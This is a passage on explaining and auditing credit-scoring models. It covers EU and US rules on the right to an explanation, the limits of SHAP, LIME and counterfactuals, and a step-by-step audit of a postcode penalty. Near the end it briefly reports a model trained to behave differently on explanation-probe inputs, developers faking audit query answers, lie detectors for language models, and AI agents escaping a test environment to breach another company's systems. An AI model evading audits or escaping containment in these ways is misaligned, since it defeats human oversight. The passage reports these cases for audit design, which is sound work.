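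The bureau has since amended Regulation B as well. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. None concerns refusal letters, but one affects how evaluators might use attributions. It eliminates the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. Under this regulation, it now matters more whether a lender treats applicants differently because of a characteristic such as sex, and less whether its results differ between groups. An exact, non-zero marginal SHAP value for sex would be strong evidence of different treatment, but a value of zero wouldn't clear the lender, which could have deliberately chosen a proxy for sex.

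### What bank supervisors want to know

Bank supervisors care more about whether a bank understands its own models than about a single applicant. The 2011 US guidance, SR 11-7, expected the staff who use a model to be able to question its assumptions when the results don't make sense. In April 2026 the US agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued as Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that summarises loan files, even if the bank relies on the summaries as heavily as on its credit scores.

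*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper that gives its authors' own views, reviews such guidance in five countries. Most of the guidance doesn't mention explainability but requires it indirectly. For example, banks have to document a model's logic and have someone independent judge whether its design is sound. The rules are strictest for risky models, and a model that nobody can explain usually counts as riskier, so banks face the heaviest demands for explanation on the models they are least able to explain.

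Supervisors disagree about how well a bank must understand a model it buys. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank must not treat such a model as fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to validate the model with the best information available. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside the firm.

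Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses of explanation methods:

- **Inaccuracy:** the explanation may not match what the model did.
- **Instability:** small changes to the input can produce very different explanations.
- **Inability to generalise:** an explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- **No ground truth:** there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
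- **Misleading interpretations:** a wrong explanation can look plausible.

The list is fair, but a supervisor shouldn't count every unstable explanation as a fault in the method. If a model refuses everyone under 21 and treats everyone else alike, the explanations for a 20-year-old and a 21-year-old should differ sharply. The lack of ground truth also matters less once someone defines the question. For example, anyone with access to the model can measure how often its decisions change when income does.

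The paper proposes that guidance should cover all of a bank's important models, not only those that determine how much capital it must hold. Banks would set a standard of explanation for each use, with higher standards for decisions that affect customers or could lose a lot of money. For critical decisions, they would use models that people can understand directly, or adequate explanation methods. Developers would have to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a range of situations. This is close to the weaker version of Rudin's proposal and probably the most useful change on the list.

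The most controversial proposal is a waiver that would let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the standard if it is clearly and significantly better than simpler models. In return, the bank would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, keep people involved, and have an automatic way to stop it in extreme conditions. For models that set capital requirements, supervisors could allow complex ones only for certain kinds of risk, or put a stricter lower limit on the resulting capital. The waiver seems reasonable for a fraud detector, because the bank soon finds out about the detector's mistakes. It is harder to defend for a model of long-term loans, because the evidence that the model is "clearly better" may come entirely from years without a recession.

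Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest requiring several explanation methods, because one may not be informative enough. This could help if banks use each method to answer a question the supervisor has asked. Without a fixed question, a bank could run six methods and report only the most reassuring result.

An example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors shows how an official explanation can go wrong. In it, an insurer uses SHAP to tell a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. But SHAP values are positive or negative amounts. Suppose the average premium is $500 and hers is $600, with SHAP values of +80 for driving history, +60 for the vehicle and −40 for location. If the insurer ignores the signs and converts these values into shares, location has a 22% "impact". The customer may well conclude that moving house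 would save her money, when her address is already saving her $40 compared with the average.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is also concerned with whether professionals can check software's recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions doesn't count as a medical device, but only if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. In 2024, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. They ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when available, but they don't prescribe an attribution method. A list of SHAP values would help a doctor see which measurements the software relied on, but she would also need to know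 how well it works for patients like hers. In the trial with biased models, doctors who saw explanations but not that information mostly failed to recover from the models' errors.

### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

In the EU, the person whom a decision affects can demand the explanation. Three laws matter most:

| Law | When it applies | What the person can demand | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
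| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | a decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and likely consequences | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | a credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of the processing | 20 November 2026 |
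| AI Act, Article 86 | a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful | clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision | disputed, as explained below |

The leading case on the GDPR is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit-checking company had actually applied to her data to reach that result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the credit-checking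 company argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. The lender could tell the applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 12, "You scored 26 and needed 30. With a debt of 10 or less, you would have passed." Her SHAP values, +4 for income and −8 for debt, don't contain this information, so a lender following the court's suggestion should run the model on altered inputs.

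Before this ruling, some national courts had accepted much less. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the overall weights of the factors across all cases, and that an Austrian court took a similar view. Overall weights can mislead a particular customer. In Górski's example, a model may give income half the weight in general, while credit history decides the customer's case. A list of overall weights seems unlikely to satisfy the newer ruling, which concerns the customer's own data and result.

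The Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a right to an explanation whenever a credit check involves automated processing of personal data. They can also express their view and ask for a review. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions "based solely" on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it, but lenders could still argue about what "strongly" meant. The directive avoids that dispute. As Górski notes, though, it doesn't define the "logic" that lenders have to explain. This could mean anything from the types of data used to the reasons for one result.

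Article 86 of the AI Act may matter less to borrowers than its wording suggests, because it applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it therefore doesn't apply to credit scoring, which seems right for ordinary consumer loans now that the directive applies. The article could still matter for other high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

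The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date for the uses that Article 86 covers is 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, an organisation could argue that nobody can rely on it before then.

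An attribution could help explain the "main elements of the decision" in Article 86, but not the system's role. If a model ranks 200 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the most important fact for the applicant ranked 150th is that no human looked at hers. Even accurate SHAP values for her ranking would leave that out.

### Whether an explanation can overturn a decision

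An applicant who is refused a loan may accept the decision and want to know what to change before she applies again, or she may think it was wrong and want the lender to reverse it. Researchers have often justified explanation methods as a way to help applicants contest decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the standard methods don't give applicants sufficient grounds to do so.

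They judge a decision by the lender's own standards. Ideally, a lender would approve exactly the people who will repay. Since it can't know this in advance, it approves people whose estimated probability of repaying is above some threshold. A decision is wrong given the applicant's features if the true probability of repayment for people with those features is on the other side of the threshold from the model's estimate.

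Suppose LIME shows that a higher income would lower the applicant's estimated chance of repaying. She is sure that this is backwards, and she is right. It still doesn't follow that the lender should have approved her. The lender in this example approves anyone above 50%:

| Income | True probability of repaying | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (the applicant) | 40% | 42% |
| 42 | 44% | 38% |

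The true probability rises with income while the model's estimate falls, so the model must be wrong in at least one of the two rows. But the lender was right to refuse her, and it would also be right to refuse the person with an income of 42. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict shows only that the model is inaccurate somewhere near the applicant. Even this holds only if the average squared error of LIME's linear formula near the applicant is smaller than the variation in the formula that comes from the predictor in question.

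Other methods do slightly better. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that the model would decide differently. If the two cases should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may not be the applicant's. Similar cases don't always deserve the same decision, since a lender can rightly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old. The Anchors method finds a rule that nearly guarantees the model's decision for nearby cases, such as "debt above 10 means refusal". If the applicant knows of a good reason for approval that applies to enough of the cases the rule covers, some of those refusals must be wrong, though not necessarily hers.

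Most models make errors somewhere, so a lender can admit to one nearby without changing its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues didn't prove their conclusion for SHAP, but they expect it to hold. They point out that a version of SHAP designed to give counterfactual meaning depends heavily on the model's predictions far from the case, so it can't even reliably detect errors nearby. Bilodeau and colleagues used the same weakness in their impossibility theorem.

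The argument excludes ethical objections, but attributions can help most with these. If an exact marginal SHAP value shows that a lender's model uses a characteristic that the law forbids it to use, the applicant has a strong complaint even if the model correctly predicted that she wouldn't repay.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision when someone challenges the prediction itself. The simplest is incorrect data. A credit file may contain a duplicate entry, or a court record for someone else with the same name. If the applicant's debt is really 9 and not 12, her score is 32 and she passes. To find this out, she needs to see the data the lender used and test corrected values in the model. An attribution can tell her which entries to check first. The lender would find it hard to object to the result without questioning its own model.

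A person can also contest a decision with evidence that the model didn't consider. A student whom a detection program accuses of cheating can show her teacher earlier drafts and the document's version history. An applicant whose file shows an unstable income could produce a signed contract for a permanent job. Freiesleben and colleagues support considering such evidence with a theorem that decisions based on more features lead to no more mistakes on average, provided the predictions are as good as the features allow.

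That result holds when a lender approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay, but stricter lenders can make more mistakes with better evidence. Suppose a lender requires a probability above 90%, and 94 of 100 similar applicants will repay. Without further evidence, it approves all of them and is wrong about 6. If new evidence divides them into 50 people who are certain to repay and 50 with a probability of 88%, the lender refuses the second group and is wrong about the 44 who would have repaid. By its own standards the lender is still better off, because a 90% threshold means that it considers a default nine times as bad as a lost customer. Its losses fall from the equivalent of 54 lost customers to 44. The argument therefore works for the lender's own interests, which Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to, but better evidence doesn't always mean fewer unjustified refusals.

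The third kind is predictive multiplicity. If 70 of 100 equally accurate models from the same training process refuse her and 30 approve her, a model chosen at random from the 100 has a 30% chance of being wrong if she should be refused and a 70% chance if she should be approved. The refusal she received is wrong only if she should have been approved, and the split alone can't establish how likely that is. The split is a good reason for a person to review her case, but a weak reason to reverse the decision automatically.

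Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence. Article 22 gives people a right to express their point of view, which could include a right to submit new evidence. One of the regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation, calls for organisations to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. They also think the right to an explanation could cover testing a model with different inputs. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling gives this last reading some support, since the court suggested telling the customer how different data would have changed the result. Requiring lenders to train 100 models and report how many give each result would go further. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals would be costly and might expose trade secrets, but reply that if an organisation can't support a real challenge to its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't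 automate them.

### Justification or attribution

Górski also thinks that technical explanations are inadequate, but for a different reason. Philosophers of science distinguish how someone reached a conclusion from how she justifies it. We expect a judge to state the facts, cite the law and connect the two with an argument, not to describe which neurons fired as she decided the case. She also can't just report that an expert witness has decided the matter. Górski argues that a bank with a credit score is in the same position. It owes the customer a justification based on the facts of her case and the relevant law and contract terms, in a form that she can act on or dispute. In his view, numerical weights and formulas may technically comply with the rules but leave the customer no better informed.

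Studies of readers support part of this. Most of the data scientists in the survey by Kaur and colleagues couldn't explain the axis of a SHAP plot, so a borrower probably couldn't either. Górski cites experiments in which lawyers didn't know what to make of text that an explanation method had highlighted.

A good justification may have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose a model refuses an applicant mainly because of her postcode, and her income is also low. A letter citing her income and the lender's duty to lend responsibly would be clear, relevant and easy to dispute, but it would hide the main reason. She might spend a year earning more and be refused again. Judges can also give reasons that differ from their real motives, but those reasons commit them in later cases and can be reviewed by a higher court, whereas a lender's letter doesn't constrain its model. Górski suggests that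 language models could eventually write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to reduce errors. This would make the problem worse unless somebody checked each letter against what the scoring model did. Under Regulation B, the letter about income would be unlawful because it doesn't describe the factors the lender scored.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, are more optimistic about attributions. They rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as whether an explanation includes only features that influence the output and whether it is stable under small changes. They then identified the properties each article of the AI Act requires and combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. For Article 86, SHAP scored highest at 0.80, ahead of Anchors at 0.68 and RuleSHAP, which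 turns SHAP values into rules, at 0.67.

SHAP's score is the average of three numbers: 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for simplicity. The perfect score for faithfulness means that exact SHAP values credit every feature that influences the output and no others. That is hard to accept, because in the regression tree from Létoffé and colleagues, SHAP gave all the credit to a feature that couldn't change the prediction and none to the feature that determined it. If SHAP's two ratings for faithfulness were 3 instead of 5, its overall score would drop to 0.67, level with RuleSHAP and just behind Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues found that their rankings didn't change when they varied the weight of each legal requirement. They didn't vary the ratings, which are their own judgements, revised from a ChatGPT draft. They warn that the scores don't prove compliance.

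Their practical advice is better than the ranking. They suggest keeping SHAP values in the technical documentation and giving users simpler rules or counterfactual examples. Their study covers only methods for extracting information from a model, not how organisations should present that information to people. Górski's objection is mostly about presentation, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. The two sides still disagree about what the "main elements of the decision" are. A carefully computed attribution can supply much of the answer if the phrase means the inputs that mattered most to the model. But if it means the reasons that entitle a lender to refuse, no calculation on the model can supply them, because a model can rely heavily on a factor that would be a bad reason to refuse anyone.

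## How an auditor can check a claim that rests on an attribution

Auditors usually see an attribution as a written claim supported by a chart. Suppose a lender's compliance report states that "postcode has a negligible influence on our decisions" and includes a chart that ranks predictors by average absolute SHAP value, with postcode near the bottom. But the model lowers the approval probability by 0.20 for the 5% of applicants who live in one flagged postcode.

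The scores are correct. The average penalty across all applicants is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, so SHAP gives each applicant from the flagged postcode −0.19 and everyone else +0.01. The average absolute score is 0.05 × 0.19 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.019. A predictor that moved every applicant's probability up or down by 0.02 would rank above the postcode.

An auditor can check the lender's sentence in five steps:

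1. Write down the claim and decide which of the four kinds it is.
2. Obtain the method, value function, baseline, data and software settings.
3. Recompute the scores independently.
4. Repeat the calculation with other baselines and other equally accurate models.
5. Test the claim directly.

Steps 2 to 4 show whether the scores are sound, but an auditor with only one day should spend it on step 5.

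### Writing down the claim

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing evidence against a specified claim, a scope, and criteria for judging whether the evidence supports the claim. The lender's sentence has none of these. "Influence" could mean that the model uses the postcode or that the postcode helps to predict defaults. "Decisions" could mean the model's output or the final answer after a loan officer reviews the file, and no number defines "negligible".

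An auditor could test a version of the claim that is about the model: "Changing the postcode of any applicant in the 2025 file, with every other input fixed, changes the model's approval probability by at most 0.01."

The auditor should also choose a starting presumption before she sees any results, because it can decide the outcome when the evidence is weak. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which this presumption determines who has to produce evidence. If the auditor presumes that the postcode has no effect, the lender passes when a small test finds nothing, but if she presumes that it might have one, the lender has to show that the effect is below 0.01.

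### Obtaining the settings

Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist, from July 2026, is a good basis for the request to the lender. They offer it as a proposal for researchers, and no standards body has adopted it. For the postcode chart, the answers might be:

| What to report | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| Model, training data and the output explained | the current model, trained on loans from 2020 to 2024; approval probability |
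| What counts as a predictor, and how the chart transforms the scores | postcode as one yes-or-no flag; average of absolute values |
| Baseline | all applicants in 2025 |
| Value function | marginal |
| How the software samples groups of predictors | it doesn't; the tree method is exact |
| Mathematical properties of the scores | they add up to the prediction minus the average |
| Approximation error and random seeds | 1,000 baseline rows, one seed |
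| Sanity check | the scores change when the model's parameters are random |
| Test of faithfulness or stability | similar scores for similar applicants |
| Known failure modes | postcode correlates with branch and income |

A lender could answer all ten items honestly and still publish the misleading sentence, because no item covers what someone concluded from the scores. The clue that the sentence is misleading is the phrase "average of absolute values" in the second row. That row also covers how the lender grouped the data, which matters because *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that someone can change a predictor's SHAP rank by choosing how to divide its values into buckets.

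The auditor also needs the code and the software version, because the attribution method can depend on both. By default, the SHAP package's method for tree models currently computes marginal attributions if the analyst supplies a baseline dataset. Otherwise, it uses the number of training cases that went down each branch of the trees. This default changed in version 0.47.

The units of the scores can also mislead. For some popular models, the package explains log-odds by default, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of approval and the probability of refusal. A cut from 0.60 to 0.40 is 0.81 in log-odds, while a cut from 0.95 to 0.75 is 1.85, so the same drop of 0.20 in probability produces very different scores. The package can check that the scores add up to the model's output, which catches some errors, but scores from an unsuitable baseline would also pass.

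### Recomputing the scores

Next, the auditor can rerun the calculation several times. If the software fills in missing values from 100 random applicants, about five will come from the flagged postcode, but two or eight wouldn't be unusual. With two or eight, everyone else's score for postcode would be +0.004 or +0.016 instead of +0.01.

Rerunning SHAP with a different baseline sample can change which predictor ranks first. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same model and the same cases, with a fresh sample of 100 baseline cases each time. For a neural network trained on a credit dataset of 45,000 records, two runs disagreed about the top predictor 43% of the time. With the same type of network on two much smaller datasets, one predictor ranked first in about 96% of runs. Explanations could be unstable even for predictions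 the model was confident about.

Hwang and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of replacing the baseline data with a few cluster averages. The runs then agreed much better, but their top predictors often differed from those computed with the full baseline. They recommend reporting the spread over several runs, which seems right whenever the software samples. An exact method reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Sarpong and Commey's example of a completed checklist reports "no sampling error" for an exact calculation with 1,000 baseline rows, but a different 1,000 rows would give slightly different scores.

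An auditor needs to run the model on cases she chooses, because comparing the lender's explanations with its decisions often can't show whether the explanations are right. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves this for explanations such as LIME's, which describe the model in a small region around one applicant. Checking such an explanation requires other applicants in the same region. If a region contains one person in 100,000, a file of 10,000 decisions will usually contain nobody else from it. With many predictors, the regions can be far smaller. The proof doesn't cover SHAP, which has no such region, but an auditor checking SHAP values also needs to run the model on cases she chooses.

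### Other baselines and other models

The same model and the same applicants give these scores for postcode:

| Baseline | Flagged postcode | Everyone else | Average absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.19 | +0.01 | 0.019 |
| Applicants from other postcodes | −0.20 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Applicants from the flagged postcode | 0 | +0.20 | 0.190 |

The average absolute score varies by a factor of 19, so it can't support the word "negligible". But in every row, applicants from the flagged postcode score 0.20 below everyone else. The auditor could have found the penalty by comparing the two groups' scores instead of averaging their absolute values.

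An auditor can check whether the lender needed the postcode by retraining the model without it. If the retrained model is just as accurate, the lender can't defend the penalty as necessary for accuracy. Hwang and colleagues found that on datasets of fewer than 1,000 cases, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. The feature ranking of a lender with that little data is therefore likely to depend partly on which training run it kept.

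### Switching the postcode

To test the claim directly, the auditor submits each application twice, once with the flag on and once with it off, and leaves everything else alone:

$$\Delta_i = f(\text{flagged}, x_i) - f(\text{not flagged}, x_i)$$

Here xᵢ stands for applicant i's other inputs. Checking 10,000 applicants takes 20,000 queries. Every difference is −0.20, so the lender's claim is false. If 500 of those applicants live in the flagged postcode, about 100 fewer of them are approved because of the penalty.

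She should look at every difference, not only the average, because a real model might penalise only some of the people in the postcode. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (2023) reports that, in data on students, absences had almost no importance overall but had a strong negative association with performance in a subgroup defined mainly by whether the parents lived together and whether the home was rural. Sorting applicants by the size of the difference and checking what the most affected have in common can reveal a group that nobody thought to define.

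The test is weaker if the lender returns only yes or no, so the auditor should ask for the probability. Suppose the lender approves anyone above 0.50 and the penalty is 0.20. An applicant who drops from 0.90 to 0.70 is still approved, so the penalty changes the decision only for people who start between 0.50 and 0.70.

A yes-or-no predictor needs two queries per applicant, but a predictor such as income has many possible values. Since scores from SHAP can't in general settle how a flexible model behaves near a case, Bilodeau and colleagues also worked out what direct querying can guarantee. By their formula, n random queries detect that a model is sensitive to a predictor with probability

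$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

where δ is the range of changes the auditor tries, ε is the smallest change in output she cares about, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries give 92%. If she changes ten predictors at once, the chance per query falls to about one in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that she needs roughly 20,000 queries for a 90% chance.

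The guarantee depends on L, the limit on how fast the model's output can change. A decision tree has no such limit because its output jumps. If a model reacts only to a loan request for exactly $7,777, thousands of random queries could miss it. The auditor's best defence is to include values that someone has reason to suspect.

### When the model has only a proxy

Suppose the lender responds by removing the postcode from the model's inputs. The new model uses the branch where each applicant opened her account, and cuts the approval probability by 0.20 for applicants from one branch. Of the applicants from the flagged postcode, 90% opened their accounts at that branch, compared with 1% of other applicants.

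Switching the postcode now has no effect, because the postcode is no longer an input to the model, and its marginal SHAP value is zero. The lender can truthfully say that its model ignores postcodes. But people from the flagged postcode lose 0.18 on average and others lose 0.002, so nearly all of the old gap remains.

Switching the branch exposes a cut of 0.20, but only to an auditor who thinks to try it and knows who uses that branch. Even then, the test can fail when there are two proxies. Suppose the model makes the cut for anyone who has either that branch or a certain telephone prefix, and an applicant has both. If the auditor changes only one, the other still triggers the cut, so she sees an effect only when she changes both.

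To find proxies, the auditor can train a model to predict the postcode from all of the lender's inputs together, because combinations can reveal what no single input does. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites browsing history as a way to infer gender. Accuracy is a poor measure when the group is rare. Always guessing "not from the flagged postcode" is right 95% of the time, and using the branch raises this only to 98.6%, although the branch identifies nine in ten of the people from that postcode. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes a criterion for proxies that practitioners can apply however rare the group is.

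After finding a proxy, an auditor still has to measure how much it matters to the model. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) describes one method: alter the other columns just enough that nobody can predict the postcode from them, run the model on the altered data, and treat the drop in accuracy as the postcode's influence. For the lender, the auditor should measure the gap in approval probability instead, because if living in the postcode has nothing to do with repayment, removing the penalty won't reduce accuracy and may improve it. If she assigns branches at random, with the same odds for everyone, the gap of 0.178 disappears. *Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) also estimates which proxies carry the influence, both overall and for each person.

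Another option is a Shapley value that can score a variable the model never received. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) describes one that averages the predictions of applicants who resemble the person in question. It could give the postcode a non-zero score here, which suits an audit for redlining, the practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. But the score would also be non-zero if people in the postcode earned less and the model used income. The auditor has to decide for herself whether income is an acceptable reason for a gap, state which inputs she treats as legitimate, and compare applicants who are alike on those inputs.

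An auditor needs more data to measure a gap between groups than to test the effect of switching an input. Suppose the lender approves 42% of applicants from the postcode and 60% of other applicants. With 100 decisions from each group, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 14 percentage points, and with 1,000 from each it is about 4.

### Direct tests and the access they need

The lender's claim was about its model, but the other kinds of claim need different tests:

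| Kind of claim | Direct test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| About the model | change the input and query the model many times | the ability to run the model on inputs she chooses |
| About the data | retrain without the predictor and compare accuracy on new cases | the data, the training procedure and computing power |
| Causal | a randomised or natural experiment | the power to change something in the world, or records of a past change |
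| Mechanistic, inside the model | change the proposed internal step and rerun the model | the model's weights and internal activity |

A mechanistic claim about the world needs an experiment on the intermediate step itself, such as the second intervention on gene M.

Suppose the lender also claims that the postcode helps to predict defaults. The auditor can train models with and without it, but the lender has repayment data only for people it approved, so the result may not hold for people it refused.

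Suppose a lender says longer repayment terms prevent defaults, because long terms have SHAP values that lower the predicted risk. Two tests could check this claim without using the model. The lender could assign terms at random to borrowers who would accept either a short or a long one, and the auditor could compare their default rates. If the lender already gives longer terms to loans above $10,000, the auditor could compare default rates just above and just below that amount, provided that borrowers didn't choose the amount to qualify for a longer term.

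Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least be able to query the trained model (black-box access). The same training data, procedure or design can produce many different models, so an auditor can't establish from those materials what the deployed model does. This is right for claims about the model, but for a claim about the data, the training data matter more, and an auditor may not need the deployed model at all. Querying also can't show whether the lender meant to penalise the postcode, so an auditor checking that needs the lender's documents and code.

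Deeper access to a model isn't always worth negotiating for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, with varying numbers of queries and levels of access. One task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, much like the postcode gap. Going from 4 to 100 queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditor networks, while seeing the model's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries help most because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. An auditor negotiating with the lender over the postcode should therefore ask for outputs on more applications before asking for the model's weights.

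Cen and Alur's claim that black-box test results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice assumes an honest developer. In another task, Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest one, who sometimes answers a query with the model's output for a different input. An auditor network that saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Access to the raw score and the internal layers raised its average result to about 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These were small simulated classifiers with five inputs, so the exact figures may not carry over to a bank's model.

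The auditor's simplest protection is to run a copy of the model herself and check that it reproduces past decisions. A model that passes this check may still treat test cases differently from real ones. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and co-authors, who trained a model to discriminate against real people but not on the artificial cases that LIME and Kernel SHAP generate. An application with one altered field is more realistic than most of those cases, so it is harder for a model to treat differently, but the auditor should also compare real applicants who are alike except for their postcode.

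Checking a mechanistic claim requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations. This access helps, but reading a model's internals isn't the same as testing a mechanism. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to tell when a language model was lying. Detectors given 100 transcripts and one internal layer did slightly better than detectors given 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. But detectors with full access that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. They had probably learned signs of one situation rather than of lying in general.

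According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside parties auditing the most advanced AI systems often have only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. Sometimes they have less access than that. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems, the only outside investigation lasted six days, and its three researchers could not query the main model involved.

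### What to sign and what to refuse

The signed statement should describe the test, with its date, its cases and its result, so that somebody else could repeat it. The figures below are invented, apart from those that come from the postcode example:

| Kind of claim | Wording to sign | Wording to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| About the model | "We switched the postcode flag for all 10,000 applicants in the 2025 file and changed nothing else. The approval probability was 0.20 lower with the flag on, for every applicant." | "SHAP shows that postcode has a negligible influence." |
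| About the data | "Among loans granted from 2020 to 2024, models without the postcode misclassified 0.1 percentage points more borrowers than models with it (95% interval −0.2 to 0.4). We found no clear evidence that it adds information." | "Postcode ranks low, so it is unrelated to default." |
| Causal | "Borrowers whom the lender assigned at random to longer terms defaulted 3 percentage points less often (95% interval 1 to 5)." | "Long terms have favourable SHAP values, so they prevent defaults." |
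| Mechanistic | "Setting this internal unit to its average value reduced the gap between postcodes from 0.18 to 0.03 for 2,000 applicants. Equal changes to ten unrelated units left it at 0.18." | "Branch and telephone prefix score highly, so the model works out where people live." |

Auditors should also reject the claim, which Sarpong and Commey found in published papers, that raising a predictor by one unit would change the prediction by that predictor's score. For example, an applicant from another area has a score of +0.01 for postcode, but switching her postcode flag on would cut her approval probability by 0.20.

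An auditor should word her claim most carefully when a test finds nothing. After the lender deletes the postcode, she could sign the statement "The model has no postcode input. We did not test whether other inputs act as proxies for it." She should not sign "The model does not discriminate by postcode" until she has measured the gap between the groups and looked for proxies.

The statement should also describe the access the auditor had. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that interpreting an audit's results properly requires knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. In the postcode audit, one more sentence would be enough: "The lender ran our queries on its own computers, and we could not confirm that the answers came from the model it uses."
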